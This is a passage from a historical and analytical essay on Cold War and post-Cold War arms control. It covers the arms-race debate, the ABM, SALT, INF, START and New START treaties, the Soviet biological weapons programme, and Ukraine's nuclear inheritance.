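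Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen from over $19 billion in its peak years before 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974, both in 1974 prices. He thought "race" was the wrong word for two countries moving in different directions. He also denied that a large threat must provoke a large response. McNamara, for example, had rejected a full missile defence of American cities because he expected Soviet offensive forces to grow. Conversely, a government that expects its rival to stand still may be tempted to overtake it, and Wohlstetter suggested that this was partly why Moscow went past the American total.

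The journal printed replies alongside the second article. Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author, and the arms control advocate Jeremy Stone objected that Wohlstetter had counted missiles and ignored what they could do. American officials had expected Soviet multiple warheads and better accuracy sooner than they came, and large missile defences that never came. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official and usually a hawk, recalled an estimate of about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and at least 6,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 of the long-range type and, as far as he knew, no short-range ones built for the purpose. That estimate was one reason the United States put several warheads on each missile, which then helped to convince Moscow that a larger defence would not work. Arms Control Wonk (2014) likewise finds the action-reaction pattern especially strong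 in these years, when both technologies were maturing.

The warhead columns of the table support the critics. American warheads nearly doubled between 1967 and 1975 while the number of missiles stayed the same, and the American lead grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 6,900. Wohlstetter considered a count of warheads misleading, since their average yield had fallen by a factor of four and a half since the late 1950s and the total area they could destroy had halved. But a small, accurate warhead threatens a missile silo more than a large, inaccurate one. Wohlstetter himself reported that American planners in the 1950s expected half their ICBMs to land outside a circle of at least 28 square miles, and that by 1974 the circle measured tenths of a square mile. The United States had limited the number of its missiles while making them better able to destroy Soviet ones.

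The Soviet Union was also catching up from far behind. At the end of 1960 it had four ICBMs, although many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in its favour. The United States then built about 900 in four years. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who coined the phrase, still thought in 1974 that his country should have acted on the supposed gap sooner. About 30% of the intelligence analysts involved had believed in the gap in 1960, and he compared a build-up to fire insurance against a 30% chance of national destruction. His comparison leaves out the security dilemma. Unlike an insurance policy, the 900 missiles threatened another country and gave Soviet planners a reason to build more of their own.

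Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to reconstruct what Soviet planners wanted. The silos they had built in the 1960s were so weak that the missiles were useful mainly for striking first. After an internal dispute called the "small civil war", Soviet leaders chose to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos that could survive an attack and retaliate. An American pause at 1,054 missiles did not make the old silos safer. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries influenced each other, but they cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that Moscow responded to American technical advances while its defence industry's need for steady production drove the number of weapons it built.

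Brown was therefore right that stopping at a fixed number of missiles would not by itself stop the Soviet Union. The episode is weaker evidence about restraint in general, because the United States did little to limit its warheads or their accuracy. Moscow answered American cuts in tactical nuclear weapons with cuts of its own in 1991, so Trachtenberg and colleagues overstate the case when they report no evidence that American restraint led others to hold back.

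Paul C. Warnke, another former Pentagon official, proposed a proper test of restraint in 1975, but Washington did not try it. He did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures but thought that a numerical lead brought no benefit, and he compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill. As his grandson recounts in Warnke (2019), *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, he wanted the United States to suspend many of its new weapons programmes and to continue holding back if Moscow froze its own build-up.

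### Why the ABM Treaty limited defences

McNamara had meanwhile been trying to interest Moscow in limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. When he made the case at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant at the idea that a country should not defend itself.

How much a missile defence helps depends on who strikes first. Suppose a country has 200 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival attacks with all of them, 800 get through. But if the country with the interceptors attacks first and destroys all but 300 of the rival's warheads, only 100 get through when the rival retaliates. A defence that does little against a full attack can therefore be valuable to an aggressor, so a rival that sees one being built has reason to fear a first strike. The rival can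 also respond by adding warheads, as the United States did to overcome the Soviet defence that Nitze described.

Soviet leaders came to accept this view. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 barred both countries from defending their whole territory and allowed each of them two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States shut its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976. Wohlstetter found the underlying doctrine perverse because it treated the power to destroy cities as relatively benign and efforts to protect civilians as the source of the danger. His objection has moral force, but it does not address the concern that defences could encourage a first strike by making it easier to stop the weakened retaliation.

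### What multiple warheads did to a first strike

The same negotiators placed no limit on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several different targets. Multiple warheads favour whichever side fires first, and the size of the advantage depends on how reliably each warhead destroys its target. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, each in its own silo, and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target silo.

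With one warhead per missile, an attacker must fire all 1,000 missiles to aim once at every silo. On average 300 silos survive, and the attacker has no missiles left. With ten warheads per missile, 200 missiles carry 2,000 warheads, enough to aim two at every silo. A silo survives both with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so about 90 survive, while the attacker still has 800 missiles with 8,000 warheads. The victim might then hesitate to retaliate.

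American officials feared almost exactly this outcome in the late 1970s. According to Podvig, a common assumption was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American ICBMs with about 210 of its own 1,400 ICBMs. Critics of détente called the coming years a "window of vulnerability". The archives show that American intelligence had overrated Soviet accuracy. It estimated that the improved missiles of the late 1970s would typically miss by 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 metres.

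That difference greatly changes how many silos survive. In the standard formula, the chance that a silo survives one warhead is 0.5 raised to the power (R/C)², where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and C is the radius within which half the warheads land. If a C of 250 metres gives the 0.7 chance of destruction assumed above, a C of 375 metres gives only 0.41. Two warheads per silo then leave about 340 silos standing instead of 90. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely had the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

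Even a perfect strike on the silos would have left American submarines at sea and some bombers in the air, and these could have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value. So the window of vulnerability probably never gave Moscow a usable advantage. It was still one reason the United States built the MX missile, with ten warheads, and the more accurate Trident II for its submarines.

The best time to ban MIRVs was before testing, as with the hydrogen bomb, but the United States flew its first in August 1968, more than a year before arms talks opened. In 1970 each government proposed a ban that the other was sure to refuse. The American version required inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet version allowed testing to continue, which would have let Moscow catch up. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that year. The Soviet Union followed in 1974, with larger missiles that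 could carry more warheads. By 1980 the Soviet Union had about 5,000 warheads on ICBMs, compared with 2,144 for the United States. The United States had gained a four-year lead in a technology that later seemed to threaten its own silos. Kissinger, who had run the policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

### SALT and the view from a satellite

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969 to 1972, or SALT I, produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers at the numbers already built or under construction, 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also capped submarine missiles, again at a higher number for the Soviet Union, but did not limit bombers, where the United States was ahead.

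The United States and the Soviet Union did not admit inspectors under the 1972 SALT I agreement. Each relied on photographic satellites, radars and listening posts, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide weapons from it. Satellite photographs could show silos and submarines under construction, but not how many warheads a missile carried. The agreement therefore limited silos and submarines, which were easy to count, and both countries added warheads in the following years.

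SALT II, signed in June 1979, partly closed this gap with a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The treaty allowed each side 820 ICBMs with MIRVs and no more than ten warheads on any of them. The US Senate never voted on it and it never entered into force, but both governments said they would broadly respect its terms. In 1985 the United States took a missile submarine out of service to stay within the limits (Norris and Cochran 1997). At full deployment, the three types of Soviet ICBM with MIRVs numbered 308, 360 and 150, according to the same source. The total was 818, two below the treaty's limit.

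### INF and START I

The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles followed a build-up. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to station American missiles in Europe unless negotiations removed the threat. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. They returned in 1985, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

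This sequence is good evidence for building first, since Moscow refused to give up the SS-20 until NATO had something to trade. It isn't conclusive, because the same American deployment had driven Gorbachev's predecessors out of the talks. A new Soviet leader with different priorities was probably as necessary as the missiles.

Under INF, Moscow also accepted the inspectors it had refused since Baruch's plan. They checked the missile bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice for years afterwards. American inspectors also lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. It made a permitted ICBM whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so they measured what left the factory and X-rayed some of the containers.

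The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, applied similar methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, when each had more than 10,000 warheads. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared. The treaty also cut the number of the largest Soviet missiles from 308 to 154. These carried ten warheads each and had caused most of the alarm about American silos. The actual warhead totals stayed above 6,000, because a bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead however many it carried. Both sides completed the cuts by December 2001.

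### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The clearest Soviet violation was of the ABM Treaty. A large radar deep inside a country can help guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the borders, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one being built near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside the border and facing north-east across Siberia. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

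Optimists about verification can point out that satellites found the radar years before it could have worked. It would have been of little use without thousands of interceptors, which would have taken many more years to build in plain view. The United States therefore had a long time to respond, and Moscow gained nothing. But Moscow did not comply when the radar was detected. It denied the violation for six years, and critics of arms control could reasonably ask what it would do where satellites could not see. East Germany gave them a partial answer in 1990, when it disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type banned under the INF Treaty. Moscow had supplied them before the treaty without telling the American negotiators.

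### Did the treaties cause stability or record it?

Many of the agreements confirmed decisions the two sides had already made. The Interim Agreement froze Soviet ICBMs close to the number Moscow was finishing anyway. Both sides gave up large missile defences after concluding that multiple warheads could overwhelm them. START I was signed at the end of the Cold War, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Steps taken without negotiation also did much to keep crises stable. Wohlstetter credited submarines, hardened silos and better control over launch orders, all of which let a government wait out a false alarm without risking its ability to retaliate.

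The case that limits made a difference is strongest where they kept a force smaller than its owner could have built. In the 1970s, some American intelligence projections had the Soviet Union reaching as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but it had about 6,400. It deployed 818 ICBMs with multiple warheads, just under SALT II's limit of 820, which suggests that the treaty had something to do with the shortfall. However, the negotiators may have fitted the limit to Soviet plans. Moscow had rejected the limit of 550 that Carter proposed in 1977. The ABM Treaty probably had a larger effect, because it gave each side some assurance about the other's future defences. In the 1960s, without that assurance, the United States had armed itself against thousands of interceptors that the Soviet Union never built.

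## Weapons given up by one side first, 1969 to 2022

Governments have sometimes given up weapons without waiting for a treaty. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme two years later. In 1991 the United States withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union announced similar cuts within days. Ukraine handed over the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for money and promises. Russia broke the most important promise, to respect Ukraine's borders, in 2014.

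### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its programme to make biological weapons, which spread disease with bacteria or viruses. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years and converted the facilities to other work. Officials doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

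Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, and then settled the final wording with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two countries removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile the weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

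At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its offensive biological weapons programme. The new programme included 40 to 50 research and production sites, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if war with the United States seemed near. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

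American restraint probably did not cause the Soviet programme's expansion. The programme dated from 1928, and by the late 1960s it was doing so badly that, according to one of its scientists, military commanders considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits two men with its revival. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind Western work on genetic engineering and saw military funding as the quickest way to catch up. He is reported, perhaps wrongly, to have said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since the 1950s, wanted to save it. Zilinskas thinks that Smirnov won over sceptical generals by telling them that the Americans had merely moved their programme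 into universities and private companies.

Many Soviet officials were ready to believe that the United States was still working on the weapons it had given up. The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists at compulsory briefings that the American work continued, although the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew it had ended. Without an inspection system, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

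From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, they continued to claim through a double agent that a secret offensive programme existed. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the Soviet decision to expand their own programme.

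### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six nearby villages, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but had no right to inspect the plant, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation for years. The Soviet military moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

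Satellites had found the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have worked, but they were little help with biological weapons. From above, a plant that makes them can look like any other, and even inspectors inside may struggle to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Western governments learned the full size of the Soviet programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main research institutes, reached Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. In the repeated game between rivals, with one round a year, a patient state cheats if it expects to go undetected for seven years.

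Exposure did not stop the programme either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about it but denied it existed. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had continued until March of that year, and in September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

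The United States did not want to make biological weapons again, so it could not credibly threaten to punish Soviet cheating by resuming its programme. Earlier detection would have given Washington more time to apply diplomatic pressure and prepare defences, but might not have changed Soviet behaviour.

### What the cheating was worth

The Soviet Union seems to have gained little from the money it spent on biological weapons. Its delivery systems were spray tanks for medium bombers and bomblets dropped from aircraft, and neither could reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that it had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles. Despite years of work on genetic engineering, the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of conventional strains. Moscow also could not deter or coerce anyone with weapons it denied having. *The Soviet Biological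 Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) treats the effort as hugely expensive research that did nothing for Soviet security.

That judgement is probably right for peacetime, but it might not have held in a war. Zilinskas thinks the NATO countries of the time were poorly prepared for a biological attack. None of the Soviet scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had been allowed to see the war plans, but they suggested that Soviet forces might have sickened the defenders of European ports and airfields, attacked China's much larger population, or spread smallpox and plague among the survivors of a nuclear war.

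An American stockpile would not have protected anyone from such attacks, but vaccines, protective equipment and detectors might have, and the convention allowed all of them. If the Soviet Union had used the weapons, the United States could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as it could have before 1969. The United States therefore lost very little by holding back, even though the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale.

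If the United States had continued its biological weapons programme after 1969, it might even have helped the Soviet one. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969. The Pentagon had also carelessly published technical details of its biological bomblets, which Soviet designers apparently copied.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

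On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, more than 2,000 weapons in total. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind intended for battlefields and naval combat, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for a reply. This resembled Osgood's GRIT, although Osgood advised starting with a much smaller step.

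Gorbachev answered eight days later by promising to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and short-range missile warheads, and to take tactical weapons off Soviet ships. Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises for Russia in January 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that the two sides together withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, and ranks these nuclear reductions as the deepest ever made.

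Both governments had their own reasons to act. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and thousands of small, portable warheads were in republics that wanted to leave the Soviet Union. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact had removed most of the targets that American short-range weapons in Germany could reach. Moscow had begun before Bush spoke. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) cites a Ukrainian opposition leader's statement, published on 12 September, that responded to the removal of Soviet tactical weapons from Ukraine. Bush therefore did not have to persuade Moscow to start withdrawing weapons, but his announcement probably made the withdrawal larger and easier to defend at home.

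The initiatives were political promises with no inspections, so neither side could check what the other did. Russia has never published the number of tactical weapons it kept. Western estimates have usually fallen between 1,000 and 2,000, several times the American number. US officials have also accused Russia of keeping ground-launched types it promised to eliminate. If they are right, Russia kept an advantage in Europe that a verified treaty might have removed.

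But neither government had time to negotiate a verified treaty. START I had taken nine years, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush's speech. By then much of the withdrawal was under way.

### Ukraine's inheritance

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, this included 2,883 tactical weapons, 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 1,068 cruise missiles for long-range bombers. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, counted only 416 bomber weapons, for a strategic total of 1,656.

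Ukraine could not fire the nuclear missiles on its territory. Yeltsin and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, held launch authority in Moscow. They were supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by telephone before any launch, but Yeltsin reportedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least a way to block a launch from Ukrainian territory. In April 1992 an engineer told him that nobody could add a blocking button without Russian cooperation. Kravchuk settled for exchanging codes with the general who commanded the missiles, an arrangement that worked only if the general chose to call him.

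Ukraine had sent the tactical weapons to Russia by May 1992. Kravchuk had stopped the transfers in February because Ukraine could not confirm that Russia was destroying the warheads, and he resumed them in April after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainian representatives observe. The strategic weapons took longer. In January 1994 the United States and Russia promised to compensate Ukraine for the nuclear material in the warheads. On 5 December 1994, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

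The 1994 Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine security assurances but no guarantee, so the United States, Britain and Russia were not obliged to defend Ukraine if one of them broke its commitments. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed conflict in eastern Ukraine, then launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and weapons but sent no troops to fight.

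### Should Ukraine have kept them?

Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had warned of much of this in 1993. He expected Russia and Ukraine to fall out because they shared a long, unprotected border, disputed Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and had large minorities in each other's territory. Russia had about three times Ukraine's population and industrial output, so he thought Ukraine could not defend itself with conventional forces alone. He argued that relying on them would also tempt Ukraine's leaders to stir up nationalism, which would alarm Moscow. He saw no chance that NATO would offer a serious guarantee, so he concluded that nuclear weapons were the only reliable deterrent, since Ukraine might use them if it was about to lose its independence.

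Steven Miller replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), but conceded that these arguments were not trivial. Ukrainian politicians were more interested in Mearsheimer's article. After an organisation gave parliament translations of both, members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

The main difficulty was that Ukraine had the weapons but no working deterrent. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates that Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to gain control of them. The SS-24 missiles, built in Ukraine, were the easiest to take over, but their minimum range of 2,700 kilometres was too long for targets in European Russia. The older SS-19s could have reached Moscow, but they used toxic fuel and were due to wear out in 1998. The bombers' cruise missiles offered the quickest route to a working deterrent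 because they had weak locks and were apparently already in Ukrainian hands.

Ukraine would have found it harder to keep a nuclear force for decades. It could not enrich uranium or make new warheads, and its existing ones would have expired within 5 to 10 years. Its space agency estimated that building the plants it lacked and a new guidance system would cost $3 billion, at a time when the economy was collapsing. Sanctions could also have cut off the Russian fuel for reactors that supplied about 30% of the country's energy.

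Even so, Sinovets and Budjeryn think Ukraine had more to build on than India, Pakistan or North Korea had when they began their nuclear programmes. They emphasise that Ukraine's leaders hardly thought about deterrence. The general staff never received an order to plan for control of the weapons. Kravchuk feared an accident, or retaliation for a launch ordered in Moscow. Others saw the missiles as a tie to Russia, because keeping them under Russian command would have meant a close military alliance with the country Ukraine had just become independent from.

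The events of 2014 and 2022 support Mearsheimer on Russian intentions and on the limits of Western help. He was wrong that Ukraine would inevitably keep the weapons, and he underestimated its army, which stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv in 2022. His argument is weakest on the months before a Ukrainian deterrent could have worked. He accepted that Russia would consider a preventive attack then, but expected Ukraine's conventional forces, the fallout and the small risk of nuclear retaliation to deter it. He may have been right, since the Russian army was in poor condition in the early 1990s. Still, Ukraine would have run a serious risk of war in 1993 to reduce the risk of war twenty years later.

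### Why Moscow matched only one of these steps

Differences in verification cannot explain why Moscow cheated after 1972 and reciprocated in 1991, because neither arrangement included inspections. Detecting a violation also helps only if the victim can respond. Russian troops were visible in Crimea in 2014, but by then Ukraine had no nuclear option it could restore in time.

Moscow's preferences are a better explanation. In 1991 its leaders wanted their tactical weapons back under secure control. In 1971 influential generals and scientists wanted a larger biological programme and could pursue it in secret. In 1994 Russia wanted Ukraine's warheads and received them, but many of its politicians had never accepted the border it promised to respect. The Russian parliament had declared the 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine illegal in May 1992, two and a half years before the Budapest Memorandum.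 Three cases, all involving Moscow, do not establish a general law. But in each case there were signs of what Moscow wanted, although in the biological case they were secret.

How much exploitation harmed a state depended largely on what it had given up. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it did not need biological weapons, and it could accept an uncertain number of Russian tactical weapons because it had other nuclear forces. Nixon and Bush could have defended their decisions even if Moscow had done nothing in return. Ukraine, by contrast, gave up its only possible route to a nuclear deterrent and depended on Russia to keep its word.

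## The end of US-Russian nuclear limits and China's build-up, 2002 to 2026

The negotiated limits of the Cold War ended one treaty at a time, beginning with the ABM Treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the treaty. He said the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but not a threat to Russian security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force. START II would have banned ICBMs with multiple warheads, which create the strongest incentive to strike first.

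No quick arms race followed. Both countries went on cutting their deployed warheads for more than a decade, and the United States built only 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russian planners worried more about the defences it might build later. In 2018 Putin presented several weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. Russia has been slow to deploy them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counts 12 missiles that carry the Avangard, a manoeuvring glider. The Sarmat heavy missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches.

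The INF Treaty lasted until 2019. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, at ranges the treaty banned. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit, and showed its launch canister to foreign officers and journalists. The display could not establish the missile's range, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Russia replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. US officials also objected that China, which had never signed the treaty, had many missiles with the banned ranges.

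The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Russia's head start gave it little usable advantage, because both countries already had missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft. But the two countries did not resume their restraint, and Russia has since fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. It also deployed the missile in Belarus in 2025.

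### New START without inspectors

Only New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, remained. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, according to Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?*. Each bomber counted as one warhead. As under START I, each side could inspect the other's bases. Both sides met the limits by 2018.

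Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would stay within the limits. The next month it stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). In *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, Drozdenko (2026) interprets the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine.

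The United States could still learn a good deal about Russia's forces without inspectors. US officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. But they had "high confidence" that it had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. As in the 1970s, satellites would probably have revealed a large secret force, but not a few dozen extra warheads inside existing missiles.

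### Putin's offer and the American refusal

New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. This was reciprocal restraint without a treaty, of the kind Schelling had described in 1960. President Donald Trump said in October that it sounded like a good idea, but in January he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026).

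New START expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Trump rejected the extension, calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", according to DW, and asked for a new one. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained the decision in Geneva the next day. He said that the United States faced several nuclear powers and that a treaty with only one of them was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. He also objected that New START left many Russian weapons unlimited. The treaty did not cover short-range warheads, of which Russia has about 1,794 and the United States about 200.

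NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, went further and overstated the case by describing an extension as the United States binding itself unilaterally, on the grounds that Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty in 2023. Russia had withdrawn from the inspections but was offering to keep the limits, and American intelligence had found no large breach of them. The offer's main weakness was that it included no inspections or data exchanges, so the United States would have had to rely on its own intelligence for another year.

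How much could it have lost in that year? Both countries had reduced the number of warheads on their missiles to stay within New START, and kept many of the removed warheads in storage. Putting them back, known as uploading, is the fastest way for either country to expand its deployed force. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 allow a rough comparison of how many warheads each could upload.

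| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads, deployed or stored | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Warheads on long-range missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 | perhaps 34 |
| Warheads assigned to long-range missiles, including those in storage | 2,695 | 2,020 | 481 |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 |

The Russian figure of 1,596 is slightly above the old limit, but the estimate is too rough to prove a violation. If both countries loaded every warhead already assigned to their missiles, the United States would add about 1,325 and Russia about 424. The United States therefore had a large reserve to answer Russian cheating, and a one-year informal limit would have put it at little disadvantage against Russia alone.

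However, the number of warheads in storage does not show how fast each side could load them. Unlike Trump, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, saw China's build-up as a reason to keep limits on Russia. Two days before the treaty expired, she told a Senate committee that the United States should not have to deal with that build-up "while simultaneously facing a rapid Russian upload campaign", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

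### The months after expiry

Neither government is known to have uploaded many warheads in the first months after New START expired. When it expired, Axios reported that American and Russian envoys had informally agreed to stay within the limits for six months while they discussed a new treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that such a deal had no agreed definitions or verification, so each side could do more or less as it liked. Lewis expected American submarines to return to sea with more warheads, a change outsiders would probably not see. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow would hold its forces steady as long as Washington did.

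The talks did not follow, and in August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject. In July, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy in Geneva, said that the United States had not announced an increase in warheads but had confirmed it was ready to load more warheads onto its missiles and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use. The United States has 76 B-52 bombers, only 46 of which counted as nuclear-capable under New START. It also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, a change that Lewis thinks it could fairly easily reverse.

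Building new missiles would take much longer. The Air Force expects its next ICBM, the Sentinel, in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). Its projected cost has risen by about 81%. The United States is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for its ships and submarines, although Kristensen and Korda note that it pledged in 1992 not to develop such a weapon. It made that pledge during the same period of unilateral nuclear cuts in which it withdrew tactical weapons from the fleet.

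The treaty's expiry ended the publication of data as well as the limits. SIPRI had used that data to estimate American and Russian forces and now has to work without it. The Federation of American Scientists' figures are not an independent check, because Kristensen and Korda prepare both sets of estimates. Britain has stopped publishing the size of its stockpile, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its stockpile and stop publishing its size. Planners who know less about a rival's force have more reason to assume the worst and arm accordingly, as American planners did in response to Soviet missile defences in the 1960s.

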